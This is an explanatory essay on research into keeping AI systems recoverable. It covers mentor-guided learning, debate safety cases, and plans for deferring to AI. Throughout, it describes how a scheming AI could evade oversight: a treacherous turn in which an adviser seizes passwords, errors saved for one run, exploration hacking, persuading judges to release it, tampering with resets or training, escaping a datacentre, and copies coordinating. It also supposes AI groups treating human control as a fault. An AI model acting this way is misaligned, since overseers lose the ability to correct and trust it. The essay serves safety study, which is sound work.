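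In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell study an agent whose objective is to survive. In each round the agent receives an input, such as a patient's scan, and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each round's payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The agent never observes this payoff, because in real life people see whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. Regret is the mentor's chance of surviving all T rounds minus the agent's.

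The agent also needs some way to apply the mentor's answers to new inputs. The three assume what they call local generalization, which limits how much risk the agent adds by using the answer for one input on another:

| μ(x, mentor's action for x) − μ(x, mentor's action for x′) | ≤ L × distance between x and x′,

where μ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe and L is a constant. For example, a spot of 3.1 mm on an X-ray probably calls for the same treatment as one of 3 mm.

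Even with this assumption, in the general case, the agent's worst-case regret tends to 1 if the share of rounds in which it asks for help tends to zero. This means the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in some environment where the mentor would certainly avoid one.

The proof divides a line of inputs from 0 to 1 into sections. Each section has its own correct action, and knowing one gives no clue to the others. Suppose there are 100 million rounds and a million sections, the agent asks the mentor 10,000 questions, and L equals 1. The agent never asks about at least 99% of the sections, so it has to guess there and is wrong about half the time. Each wrong guess has at most a one-in-two-million chance of causing a catastrophe, and the average is one in four million. But the agent makes about 50 million wrong guesses, so its chance of avoiding a catastrophe is roughly four in a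 million. Because the agent gets no feedback from the rounds in which it guesses, a tiny ρ (the most that one decision can matter) doesn't protect anyone here.

### Learning from a mentor

The result becomes positive if the mentor's way of acting is simple enough to learn. Plaut, Zhu and Russell assume that the agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and that this class has either a finite Littlestone dimension or a finite VC dimension. The Littlestone dimension is roughly the number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best possible learner. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains every possible pattern of answers. A finite VC dimension is the weaker condition, so they also require that nobody can choose the inputs too precisely.

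Their algorithm runs a standard learning method over the class, with occasional questions to the mentor at random times. Before taking an action, the agent looks for earlier inputs on which the mentor took the same action. If the nearest one is too far from the current input, the agent asks for help. The learning method limits the number of mistakes, and the distance check limits the harm from each. Over T rounds with n-dimensional inputs, total regret shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)), while the number of questions grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). So the total chance of catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and the agent needs help in a shrinking share of rounds.

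This agent's only task is to avoid catastrophe. In 2025, Plaut and colleagues extended the result to agents that must also earn rewards, in Markov decision processes with infinitely many states, irreversible actions and no resets. They keep the assumptions about the policy class. Local generalization now means that using the mentor's action for a similar state leads to nearly the same probabilities for the next state as using the mentor's action for the current one. The agent must also observe its state fully and measure distances between states perfectly.

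The proof bounds the gap between the mentor's total reward and the agent's by splitting it into two parts. The first is how much less reward the mentor would earn by acting in the agent's states than in its own. The second is how much less the agent earns in its own states than the mentor would earn there. An algorithm that avoids catastrophe in general keeps the agent's states close to the mentor's, so the first part is at most T times the regret from the catastrophe problem. Since that regret shrinks towards zero as T grows, the product grows more slowly than T.

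Regret and the number of questions both grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The figures below leave out constants and logarithms, and are based on each round being worth one unit.

| Dimensions (n) | Growth rate | Share of a million rounds | Rounds before the share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^(3/4) | 3% | 10^8 |
| 10 | T^(21/22) | 53% | 10^44 |
| 100 | T^(201/202) | 93% | 10^404 |

With one dimension, the agent soon becomes fairly independent. Over a million rounds, it needs help in about half of them with ten dimensions and in nearly all of them with a hundred. This is because the mentor's answers have to cover the whole space of states, which grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Plaut and colleagues describe the bounds as "only barely sublinear" when there are many dimensions and don't consider the algorithm ready for practical use. They suggest that an initial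 set of recorded examples could help considerably, since the agent wouldn't have to learn everything by asking.

In 2019, Kosoy obtained a regret bound for an agent with a mentor, assuming a finite number of possible processes that each have finitely many states. As Cohen, Catt and Hutter describe it, Kosoy's agent takes an action in a state only if it has seen the mentor do so there. Plaut and colleagues point out that the agent can outperform its mentor if the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one, because the agent learns which safe actions give the most reward. However, the bound grows in proportion to the number of states, and the agent has to update its beliefs about every possible process. In the real world, an agent probably never meets exactly the same state twice.

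### An imitator that asks when its hypotheses disagree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) drops rewards and studies how an agent can safely imitate a person, called the demonstrator. The imitator starts with a list of hypotheses about how the demonstrator behaves, each with a prior weight, and updates the weights whenever it sees the demonstrator act. In each round it considers only the leading hypotheses, meaning those whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of all hypotheses ranked as high or higher. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any leading hypothesis assigns to it, and uses the remaining probability to ask the demonstrator to act.

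For instance, suppose one hypothesis assigns a 90% probability to approving a request and 10% to refusing it, while another assigns 60% and 40%. The imitator approves with probability 60%, refuses with probability 10%, and asks with the remaining 30%.

This rule could also protect people against a treacherous hypothesis. Suppose one hypothesis predicts an official's behaviour perfectly for 99 rounds, then predicts that the official will hand over the network passwords in round 100. No evidence from the first 99 rounds can distinguish it from the true hypothesis. But the true hypothesis gives that action a probability of zero, so the minimum is zero, and the imitator won't hand over the passwords on its own. If the treacherous hypothesis gives the action a probability of one, no action is possible under both hypotheses, and the imitator is sure to ask the official. The official keeps the passwords,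 which refutes the treacherous hypothesis before it does any harm.

The protection lasts as long as the true hypothesis stays among the leading ones. If its prior weight is w, the probability that it always stays there is at least 1 − α/w, which is 99.9% when α is a thousandth of w. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also prove that the imitator asks the demonstrator less and less often, and that events that would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge remain unlikely with the imitator in charge.

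These guarantees are very weak numerically. In a toy example, the imitator recommended restaurants to fussy clients of a travel agency, using about half a million hypotheses and an α of 10^(−14). It asked about 490 times in 32,768 rounds, and no client left in any of 20 runs. If all hypotheses start with equal weight, the theorem limits the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking to about 2 × 10^50, so the imitator could ask in every round for longer than anyone could run it. The theorem about unlikely events is similarly weak. With ten actions, a w of 0.001, an α of 0.00001 and 1,000 rounds, it gives a useful limit only if the demonstrator's own chance of causing the event is below about e^(−600,000,000). The experiment suggests that the method can work much better than the theory guarantees, but it was small and the task was harmless.

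The list also has to include the true hypothesis. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede that this is often unrealistic, because no computational model of a person is exactly right. They think an approximate version is plausible but don't prove one.

### What the mentor and the learner have to be like

In all these results, the learner gets its safety from a mentor, so the mentor must already be safe. An agent that copies a mentor with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe per round has no regret, but only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds without a catastrophe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better not to use the AI system when no almost perfectly safe mentor exists.

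A mentor may behave safely without being able to recognise danger. Cohen, Catt and Hutter point out that people may avoid some very dangerous sequences of actions only because they are complicated and unfamiliar. The same people might not see the danger if an AI system proposed one. This favours methods in which the mentor demonstrates what to do over those in which the mentor approves or vetoes the system's proposals. But people can't demonstrate work that is beyond them, which is the work developers most want advanced AI to do.

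Mentors must also be available and willing to answer. In the models of Plaut and colleagues, the mentor follows a fixed policy and replies to every question. No action by the agent can kill, deceive or bribe the mentor, or cut the connection. The 2018 debate game protects its judge in the same way. If the ministry's adviser can lock its mentor out of the building, the mentor's answers depend on the adviser's earlier decisions, and the theorems no longer apply as stated.

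The largest gap is that Plaut and colleagues assume a cooperative learner. They allow an adversary to choose difficult inputs, but the agent follows the algorithm it was given and asks for help whenever the algorithm requires it. In a treacherous turn, the learner is the adversary, so an adviser that intends to seize the networks will not ask in round 100 whether it should.

Developers could run the check outside the adviser, on a separate system that blocks any action the mentor has never taken in a similar situation. Because the check covers the action as well as the input, it would be a real obstacle to betrayal even in a situation that looks familiar. But it would work only if the system's measure of similarity captures what makes an action dangerous. A harmless software update and one with a hidden back door may look almost identical, and an adviser trying to get past the check would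 have a strong reason to search for such pairs. Local generalization would have to hold even for cases that an intelligent adviser picks to defeat the check, and the adviser must not be able to tamper with the separate system.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitator comes closest to dealing with a treacherous learner, because it allows individual hypotheses to be treacherous while a fixed rule decides how much influence each one has. Training today's large language models instead produces a single network, with no explicit list of hypotheses and no guarantee that an honest one is among the most influential. Developers could train several networks and have the system ask for help whenever they disagree. But networks trained in similar ways may share the same fault, and if they all betray people in the same round, they won't disagree and the system won't ask for help.

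## Where safety arguments from debate rely on recovery

Researchers proposed debate for tasks that no mentor can demonstrate. It should help against a system that hides something, because the system's opponent gains by revealing what it hides. But somebody must hear the objection, act on it and still be able to judge the next debate.

### The judge in the 2018 proposal

Irving and colleagues accepted that a strong misaligned AI might talk a human judge into doing something dangerous through text alone. They doubted that one short sentence would be enough, so they suggested keeping statements short enough that an attack would take many of them. The opposing debater would then have time to point out the attempt and win. They also hoped that developers could safely detect early attacks, for example by noticing that one debater had suddenly begun to win whenever it spoke first. They admitted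 that this doesn't cover treacherous turns "where the first successful hack frees a misaligned agent".

The software that runs the debate has a similar weakness. A debater might break into it and change the scoring so that both sides win every debate from then on, which would leave its opponent with nothing to gain by objecting. According to Irving and colleagues, people are safer if the debaters stay honest throughout training, and safer still if debate can also correct a sudden, large defection. If people can rely only on the debaters' honesty, one big disturbance may be enough to end it.

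The account of training also relies on recovery. Irving and colleagues worry about a cycle in which both debaters become honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, and then lose "for a while" to a debater that has gone back to lying. In a board game, those losses waste some matches, but a ministry that acts on the verdicts has to survive the period in which the lying debater wins.

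Safety arguments from debate treat each debate as a separate game because one side's win is always the other's loss, so a debater gains nothing by planning beyond the current debate. This reasoning is correct as long as no debate changes the judge or the scoring, but it doesn't apply to a debater that can replace the judge.

Irving and colleagues say they didn't design debate to solve robustness problems, such as a system that behaves differently in new situations, and that developers will also need other methods. They add that a trained system can give its answer without a debate. That saves time, but a system that waits until then to betray its users has no opponent to expose it.

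### Winning by removing the judge

Michael Cohen, who co-wrote the theorem about agents that have to explore every trap, raised a more direct objection in a July 2020 forum post, *The “AI Debate” Debate*. He argued that either debater, even if winning were its only goal, could gain by persuading the operator to run a program that seizes power, gets rid of the operator and declares that debater the winner.

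Cohen thinks the danger depends on how far ahead a debater looks. He imagines a chatbot that prints one word at a time and tries to influence what the operator types. If it tries to influence only the next reply, he is fairly sure it will never construct a dangerous argument, but it will also be useless. If it tries to influence enough later replies, he thinks it would very likely take over the world to control them. Developers could start with short debates and lengthen them until the system becomes useful. But a length that is safe on one topic may be dangerous on another, and he suspects debates about stopping other people's dangerous AI are among the riskiest.

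Having an opponent doesn't reassure him much, because both debaters have the same motive. He compares them to two basketball players who shoot at one hoop from opposite sides, so their balls keep colliding above it. If both keep trying, one of them will probably score.

Cohen is much less worried than others that judges may be too weak to tell good arguments from bad ones. He doesn't consider this an existential failure, so in his view developers can try debate, adjust how they evaluate it, and give up if nothing works. To make the trials safe, he proposes shutting the judge in a sealed room and ending the debate as soon as the judge leaves. Nothing the judge does outside can then change the result, so a debater has no reason to influence the judge's actions there.

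The safety the room provides depends on what the debater wants. A debater that cares only about winning the current debate has no reason to make a wrong answer harmful as well as persuasive. But a schemer in Carlsmith's sense, which performs well now to gain power later, cares about what happens after the judge leaves. Even an innocent mistake can do permanent damage if officials act on it. Irving and colleagues warned that when judges aren't good enough, "successful lies could be disastrous". Trial and error is therefore reasonable for answers that people can check before using them, or whose effects they can reverse, but not for every misjudged answer.

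Christiano replied to Cohen that safety and usefulness are hard to separate. He argued that debate is probably safe only if it is competitive, meaning that its honest answers are about as good as those a malicious AI could produce. People need those answers to keep malicious systems in check. If the honest answers are worse, people again have to supervise a much smarter AI by themselves. He also doubted that Cohen's scenario would happen often in practice. If an AI could easily kill its operator to win a debate, somebody else's AI would probably have killed the operator for money already.

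That last argument lowers the importance of a fatal debate, but not its probability. It depends on many projects having similar capabilities, and Christiano agreed that safety matters separately when one project is far ahead or progress is very fast. Cohen expected the leading one or two teams to be months ahead, perhaps more than a year, in building systems powerful enough to kill everyone. Christiano expected many people to have valuable systems long before that. Cohen became less confident and suggested separate research plans for the two cases. The disagreement matters for recovery because, if Christiano is right, the first serious betrayals would probably come from systems that others can still contain, whereas if Cohen is right, the first system able to betray its operators may have no rival.

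### Four claims about a research agent

Five years later, Buhl and colleagues put the walls around the AI system instead of the judge. Their safety case covers an agent that does AI research inside a company, on questions that would take a person 5 to 15 days. A developer would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, in which neither could do much better by playing differently.
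2. Near such an equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Online training keeps the error rate in use from rising above a somewhat higher level, ε.
4. With an error rate of ε, the agent can't cause unacceptable outcomes.

The claims about training concern the quality of the answers, and the obstacles to establishing them have little to do with recovery. One obstacle is exploration hacking, in which a debater avoids trying a high-reward strategy so that training never reinforces it. It might hold back a good counterargument it doesn't want people to know about. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to rule this out and call it a major gap. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), where the four work, posted a forum version in May 2025. A commenter there thought a complete solution would be almost as hard as alignment itself, because developers would have to be able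 to extract any secret the AI knows, including a password they could check but never guess.

Another obstacle is an argument with a flaw that neither debater can find. Prover-estimator debate is meant to stop such arguments from winning. In this protocol, a prover breaks an argument into smaller claims and an estimator assigns them probabilities. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proves that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, using a similar amount of computation. A developer needs this average-case result to limit ε′, but it doesn't establish which answers are wrong or how much harm they do.

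Recovery becomes essential once the agent is in use. An agent that only pretended to be honest in training may now behave differently. Online training corrects this only after the agent has acted badly, so people must be able to recover from those actions. Buhl and colleagues accept that two claims no longer hold in a high-stakes setting, namely that the error rate stays low and that the errors are tolerable.

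### An offline datacentre that developers keep resetting

The system has two copies, an oracle and an agent. The oracle discusses research with the developers but can't run code, and the developers log and monitor its conversations. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection. The developers send it a question and let it run for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, in which it does one or two weeks' worth of human work. It can use the datacentre in any way during that time. It then sends back something like a research paper, and the developers reset the datacentre.

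Inside the datacentre, the reset is built in as the means of recovery, so if the agent wipes the disks or falsifies an experiment, its changes last at most until the end of the run. The remaining risk comes from what leaves the datacentre. Buhl and colleagues list three possibilities: a false research paper, malicious code hidden in the exported files, and the agent escaping. They work out the argument only for false papers, and say that similar or other arguments could cover the rest. The oracle needs a separate case that deals with persuasion and blackmail.

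A false paper is also the easiest of the three to recover from. It causes harm when people build on it, so they may have time to find the error first. In contrast, resetting the agent does nothing to a copy that has already escaped.

Before using a paper, developers train a version of the model as a checker and hold *n* debates about whether the paper is true. They accept the paper only if it passes every debate. Suppose a false paper has a 10% chance of passing each debate. If the debates are independent, its chance of passing five is one in 100,000. A true paper that has a 95% chance of passing each debate passes all five 77% of the time, so the extra security means rejecting fairly few true papers.

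But the checks come from the same model and may share its blind spots. If one false paper in a hundred contains a flaw that the checker always misses, at least 1% of false papers will pass, however many debates developers hold. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), which concerns a person questioning a single model, gives the condition for repeated checks. The limit on each check's chance of passing a false claim must hold whatever dialogue came before it, because the model's earlier answers can influence what the person asks next.

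The experiment in the 2018 debate paper shows on a small scale how an adversary finds a judge's blind spots. Irving and colleagues trained a judge to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels. When the pixels were random, the judge was right 59.4% of the time, and its errors were spread fairly widely over the digits. When two debaters chose the pixels, accuracy rose to 88.9%, but the successful lies were concentrated on 8s and 9s. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9.

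### How many errors a disaster takes

Some errors will remain, and a scheming agent might make them where the judges can't see them. Buhl and colleagues therefore treat every error as if the agent had chosen it to do as much harm as possible. They define Z as the smallest number of bad actions that can cause an unacceptable outcome in the given setting. They then argue that effective sabotage takes Z bad actions and that the agent's error rate is too low for it to take that many in one run. They leave the value of Z to threat modelling, in which experts work through the ways an attack could happen.

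Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run and ε is 0.001, so it makes one error per run on average. The table gives the chance of at least Z errors in a run if errors are independent, calculated from the binomial distribution. It also gives the chance that at least one run in a year has that many errors, with two runs a day, and the highest possible chance per run if errors are not independent.

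| Z | One run, independent errors | One year, independent errors | One run, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | nearly certain | 100% |
| 2 | 26% | nearly certain | 50% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 93% | 20% |
| 8 | 0.001% | 0.7% | 13% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 0.008% | 10% |

If a disaster takes five errors (Z = 5), a single run looks fairly safe, since the chance of five or more errors is about 0.4%. If it takes only one (Z = 1), the argument fails, because the agent is more likely than not to make at least one error. Escape from the datacentre might take only one error if the walls have a single exploitable hole.

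Over a year, a 0.4% risk repeated 730 times makes it very likely that at least one run will contain five or more errors. Developers who want to keep the yearly risk below 1% need a Z of at least 8. If the error rate ε is 0.005 instead of 0.001, the chance of five or more errors in one run rises from 0.4% to about 56%.

However, this argument depends mostly on errors being independent. An agent that averages one error per run could make five errors in one run out of five and none in the others, which would give it a 20% chance of reaching Z = 5. In general, an average error rate guarantees only that the chance of reaching Z errors is at most the average number of errors per run divided by Z. Raising Z from 5 to 10 cuts the risk by a factor of more than 30,000 if errors are independent, but only by half in the worst case. A scheming agent has a strong incentive to save its errors for one run,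 so the argument has to rule out something closer to the worst case.

Online training limits this kind of saving up, but only after a delay. An agent that suddenly turns on its users can take *k* bad actions before the first retraining. If *k* is 10 and Z is 5, it can reach Z before it is retrained, even if its average error rate over the whole period stays below 0.001. So Z has to be larger than *k*, preferably much larger, for retraining to happen in time.

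### The part of the loss that training doesn't remove

Buhl and colleagues also mention a continuous version of the argument, which replaces the line between acceptable and unacceptable outcomes with an amount of lost value. They suggest that a developer could claim a regret of

O(ρk√T + ρε′T),

where ρ is again the most that one decision can matter and T is the number of decisions. They offer this as a form the claim could take and don't prove it.

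The term ρk√T is Christiano's bound, which assumes that training rewards the right decisions. Debate doesn't fully meet this assumption, because the wrong answer wins in a fraction ε′ of cases. Retraining on those verdicts won't correct these errors. Over T decisions there are about ε′T of them, and each can cause a loss of up to ρ, which gives the term ρε′T.

With ρ = 0.00001, k = 10 and a million decisions, Christiano's term is 0.1 of the total value. If ε′ is 0.001, the new term adds only 0.01, but it doesn't shrink as decisions become more numerous and proportionally less important. With 10 billion decisions that each matter 10,000 times less, Christiano's term falls to 0.001 while the new term stays at 0.01. The average loss per decision can remain at ρε′ for as long as people use the system, so the system is no longer "no-regret" in the language of learning theory. If decisions stay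 equally important as their number grows, the new term alone reaches the total value after 100 million of them, or after 1,000 if a single decision can lose everything.

To lower this loss, developers need better verdicts. Retraining more often reduces only Christiano's term.

The count of errors and the bound can also give conflicting results for the same system. For the catastrophe that happens once 100 harmless preconditions are all met, Z is 100, which looks like a wide margin for an agent that makes one error per run. But ρ is 1, because meeting the last precondition loses everything, so the bound is useless. The count is the better guide here, provided that every run starts with none of the preconditions met, which the resets are supposed to ensure. If 99 preconditions are still met after a reset, perhaps because they depend on papers the developers have already published, one more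 bad action in the next run causes the catastrophe.

### What could defeat the argument

Buhl and colleagues list several defeaters, meaning facts that would undermine the argument if they turned out to be true.

The first is rising capability. Online training may make the agent more capable as well as more honest, and a more capable agent may need fewer actions to do the same harm. The error rate could also rise. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that in earlier experiments, oversight succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger. If Z fell from 5 to 3 while ε doubled to 0.002, the chance of disaster in one run would rise from 0.4% to about 32%, even with independent errors. A calculation made before deployment could be badly out of date within months.

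Subtle sabotage over a long period is harder to count. The agent could write papers that mislead overall even though every statement in them is true, and a debate over whether a paper contains untrue claims would not catch this. Buhl and colleagues also use debate to check the agent's individual actions during the research, which helps somewhat, but they expect to need other methods for errors that only cause harm in combination.

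Agents in different runs might also coordinate by interfering with the reset and leaving something behind for their successors. They might even coordinate without leaving a message, because copies of the same system can predict one another's choices. If each copy adds a small part of a larger sabotage and expects the others to do the same, errors accumulate across runs. Ten runs contain 10 errors on average and have a 97% chance of containing at least five.

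Online training makes it harder to isolate the runs, because the agent's updated parameters can carry information from one run to the next. Resetting the parameters prevents this but also discards the corrections from training. Developers could keep only the updates based on trusted verdicts, but the agent's own behaviour helped produce the data for those updates, so they could still carry information between runs.

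People may not follow the protocol, or the agent may tamper with it, for example by disabling online training. Either would remove the correction that the claim about the error rate depends on. Buhl and colleagues propose that outsiders regularly verify that the protocol is being followed, which should catch a careless company more easily than an agent that falsifies the logs.

In the forum discussion, a sceptic expected the debaters and the simulated human judge, perhaps acting together, to persuade people to let them out. One of the sketch's four writers agreed on UK AISI's page that the low-stakes claim is "the weakest part" of the argument. The writer said the four had not emphasised enough that the setup might fail, either through persuasion or because the agent interferes with training inside the datacentre. They had spent less time on this part because they hoped to move on to high-stakes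 settings, where the argument would look quite different.

The writer still hoped that control techniques could deal with these problems for some time. AI control consists of measures, such as monitoring and restricted access, that are meant to work even if the AI tries to defeat them. Debate would then catch subtler research sabotage. This division of labour is reasonable, but developers would need a separate argument that the controls hold. As of October 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that nobody has demonstrated a safety case based on control, although researchers do apply control techniques to running agents.

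### Extending debate to high-stakes settings

Buhl and colleagues don't expect the low-stakes claim to hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems, so they see the sketch as useful mainly for an early, carefully confined system that might do essential research on aligning its successors. This requires a period when AI systems are good enough to help but can't yet break out. The sceptic in the forum discussion doubted that such a period would last long enough to be of much use, but was thinking of a different kind of AI from today's language models.

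Buhl and colleagues have two hopes for high-stakes settings. One is to apply something like online training to candidate actions before the agent carries any of them out. The agent would propose many actions, debate would keep the share of bad candidates below ε, and choosing among them would reduce the expected loss further. When a judge rejects a bad candidate, the action hasn't been carried out yet, so people can correct the mistake without having to recover from its consequences.

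The benefit of generating several candidates depends on how the system chooses among them. Suppose it generates ten, each with an independent 0.1% chance of being bad. If it picks one at random, the risk stays at 0.1%. If it can recognise the bad ones, the risk almost disappears, since all ten would have to be bad. But if a bad candidate always looks best to the judge, the system picks it whenever there is one, and the risk rises to about 1%. Buhl and colleagues think that this approach might repair the claim that the error rate stays low, but would only partly repair the claim that the errors are tolerable.

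They also hope that the evidence developers need about training will help them predict how the model behaves in dangerous situations. Ruling out exploration hacking may require a method for finding "bad contexts", inputs on which the model would behave differently. The same method could generate training examples that resemble real use closely enough to leave few surprises. They also suggest that a proof of a low error rate should make people put significant weight on the system's intentions being fully aligned, and that the errors judges miss may tend to be minor.

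That last suggestion is plausible for honest mistakes, because people usually look harder at decisions with serious consequences. It is much less plausible for a treacherous system, which gains nothing from a minor error and would save its deception for the most important decision. A proof that the system is wrong at most once in 1,000 cases doesn't distinguish honest mistakes from deliberate ones, and their worst-case treatment of errors doesn't rely on the suggestion. They say they are far from confident in either hope but think both are worth pursuing.

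Later work has mostly addressed individual parts of the argument. In a talk called *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau describes using the debate safety case to split alignment into smaller problems that many researchers could work on in parallel, and hopes the same problems would matter if another oversight method replaced debate. *Comprehension Audits* found no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols, which include debate, in production. A developer making the argument today would therefore have no published record of real use from which to estimate ε or Z.

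## Where plans to defer to AI systems rely on recovery

Buhl and colleagues confine their research agent to a datacentre that people can reset, and hope it will help align its successors. Those successors may eventually do work that people can neither check nor contain. In a February 2026 Redwood Research post on deference, Ryan Greenblatt considers what to do at that stage. His plan relies on starting with AI systems that won't betray anyone and will correct their own remaining faults, rather than on people recovering from a betrayal.

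### Partial and full deference

Greenblatt treats deference as a matter of degree. It depends on how much control people keep, meaning how safe they would be if the AI were trying to harm them, and on how much of the AI's work they accept without checking. At one extreme, developers assume that the AI is the worst possible schemer and rely entirely on monitoring and restrictions. At the other, they defer fully, keeping no control and checking none of the AI's work.

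Under partial deference, people might let AI systems do alignment research unchecked but keep strategic decisions for themselves, with enough monitoring to catch a clumsy betrayal but not a clever one. Greenblatt expects deference on individual tasks to become important well before full deference. The ministry could let its adviser write parking rules without review, because officials can repeal a bad rule. Under full deference, the ministry would also give the adviser the networks and accounts that officials use to issue orders, which the adviser seized without permission in round 100.

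The post makes a large assumption, that somebody has already ruled out scheming. Greenblatt thinks that if developers carry on as they are, somewhat more of the risk comes from AI systems that aren't aligned, wise or competent enough than from schemers. For a careful developer with months to spare, though, he thinks schemers probably account for most of the remaining risk. He mentions recovery as one advantage of deferring to weaker systems, since people would have a better chance of regaining control if the systems turned out to be scheming, but he adds that this "isn't really a promising hope".

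If deference goes well, people can still correct the AI. Greenblatt wants the systems to stay corrigible to some group of people, meaning they obey the group, are honest with it, don't manipulate it and let it change their rules. People would still decide long-term questions such as how to govern the Earth. In principle they could reverse the handover at any time, but only if the AI lets them. If the AI is corrigible, the handover hardly lowers V, the value of the best future people can still bring about, because the AI would return control on request, but if it is a schemer, V collapses on the day of the handover.

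### The Basin of Good Deference

The first AI systems don't have to be perfect, because part of their job is to make later systems better. Greenblatt says that systems are in the "Basin of Good Deference" if they are aligned, wise and competent enough to make their successors more so, without taking over or causing a catastrophe. This extends the older idea of a basin of corrigibility, in which an AI that is corrigible enough helps people to make it more corrigible. Greenblatt thinks corrigibility alone isn't enough, because an obedient AI with poor judgement could still build a dangerous successor too soon.

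He gives no equations, but a toy model shows which errors a basin could correct. Let e be the error of one generation of AI systems, meaning how far their alignment and judgement fall short. In each round, one generation builds the next. As long as e is below 1, the builders halve the error they pass on, but new circumstances may add a shock s:

next error = e/2 + s.

Once the error reaches 1, the systems no longer correct it, and it grows.

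Without shocks, an error of 0.4 halves each round, to 0.2, then 0.1, then 0.05. But if a shock of 0.9 arrives in the first round, the error becomes 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1, which is outside the region where correction works. The same 0.9 spread evenly over ten rounds does no lasting damage, because with a shock of 0.09 each round the error falls towards 0.18. In this model, systems that start inside the region where correction works can survive any number of shocks below 0.5.

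The time between shocks also matters. If the error starts at 0.4, a shock of 0.5 raises it to 0.7. If a shock of 0.7 comes in the next round, the error reaches 1.05 and keeps growing. With one shock-free round in between, the error peaks at 0.875 and then shrinks.

The edge of the basin may also move if more capable systems need better alignment to be safe. Suppose there are no shocks, and the limit on error starts at 1 and falls by 70% per round. After one round, the error is 0.2 and the limit is 0.3, so the systems are still in the basin. After two rounds, the error has fallen to 0.1 but the limit has fallen to 0.09, so the systems have left the basin even though their alignment has improved.

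Greenblatt has a similar worry about what he calls the "deference-goodness tax", the extra work needed to keep AI systems in the basin, compared with the work of making them more capable. It could be negligible or ten times the capability work. He expects it to become small eventually, partly because abundant AI labour should help alignment work more than capability work. A developer can also think of the tax as a lead over rivals, such as three months. The AI systems might be able to extend that lead by coordinating with foreign adversaries, sabotaging them, or persuading governments to change their policies.

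Greenblatt estimates that if the systems get a good start and about a month's lead, the chance that they would manage the risks successfully is ">90%?" (the question mark is his). He gives no probability for the good start. If a developer had a 60% chance of a good start and always failed without one, a 90% chance of success afterwards would make the overall chance of success 54%.

He is also unsure how the basin works and how easy it would be to enter. He is fairly confident, though not certain, that something like it exists. Without a basin, people could defer to AI systems on other tasks but not on making further deference safe. He finds it more plausible that the basin exists but is very hard to reach. The systems might not be able to tell whether they had reached it, or therefore how much effort to spend on their own alignment.

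A bad first handover can lead directly to catastrophe rather than just delay the work. Developers who did a mediocre job could tell the systems to be very cautious about building anything more capable. In the toy model, this makes the shocks smaller and less frequent, which helps if the error starts below 1. But Greenblatt notes that caution doesn't help if the systems are scheming or have sufficiently bad judgement. In the model, such systems start outside the basin.

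### Correction by people and correction by AI systems

The basin is a theory of how AI systems recover from their own errors. It doesn't require people to notice those errors, and under full deference they probably couldn't. Greenblatt describes projects in which thousands to hundreds of thousands of AI instances work for months at perhaps 50 times human speed, so each instance would do more than twelve years of work in three months. People might not know enough about the work to see what had gone wrong, and might be too slow to fix it even if they saw it.

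Deciding whether to stop would therefore be part of the AI systems' job. Greenblatt wants them to keep checking how well deference is going and to bring people back in if that seems better than the alternatives. But he thinks that if the systems are better than people at repairing the situation, and nobody can slow AI development down, letting them continue the repair would be better than halting, even when things are going wrong.

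This would cover many honest failures. A system that finds its forecasts getting worse, or its successors becoming less truthful, has good reason to say so. Several systems with different training could watch one another for gradual changes in their values, and Greenblatt wants to avoid kinds of change that spread between systems or affect many at once. But AI systems correct only what enough of them still regard as a fault. If the whole group comes to believe that people shouldn't have the last word, it will treat human control as the fault to correct. A scheming system also has no reason to call people back.

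People who can still find the fault and control the hardware can also correct a hostile system, which the basin can't do, but they are slow. Both kinds of correction can exist together for a while. For example, under partial deference, people can make up for an AI's weak strategic judgement until a later system is good enough. Greenblatt thinks people should move to full deference once the systems are securely in the basin, because human work would quickly become too slow to compete.

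### What other proposals require before a handover

Joshua Clymer's *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (2025) sets a different standard, which is that a handover must be safer than leaving people in charge, not safe in absolute terms. To meet it, AI agents must be more capable than the people they replace at everything the task requires, and more trustworthy, meaning they will keep behaving as safely as they did in tests. To test capability, developers could remove a year's research from the training data and see whether the agents rediscover it. In a later post, *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do*, Clymer suggests withholding everything after 2020 and checking whether the agents make superhuman forecasts.

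Trust is harder to establish, and Clymer offers four arguments that could support it. Developers might show that the agents are roughly aligned and will stay that way, or that the agents can keep one another in check even if they aren't. They might have AI systems do years' worth of supervised research on whether to defer to AI, until more human research would add little. Or they might give the agents incentives to behave well, such as a share in the company's profits or a reward for reporting another agent's misconduct.

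The argument from alignment is similar to Greenblatt's basin. If the agents start out safe, they will try to stay safe and pass this on to their successors at each step. Clymer compares alignment to a ball in a bowl, which rolls back after a small push but leaves the bowl after a big one, though he says he doesn't know whether alignment behaves like this. He argues that AI agents could investigate the question as well as people could, so the comparison with people still favours the handover.

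A comparison with people has to include what happens after a failure, though. Two groups could fail equally often but differ greatly in how much they could recover. Clymer describes a philosophical idea that spreads through a population of identical agents and changes their values. Human overseers might have noticed and stopped it, whereas every agent that read it might be convinced. He therefore requires that the agents' failures be no more similar to each other than an agent's failures are to a human's. This condition is hard to meet for systems with similar training, and a test of average behaviour wouldn't establish it.

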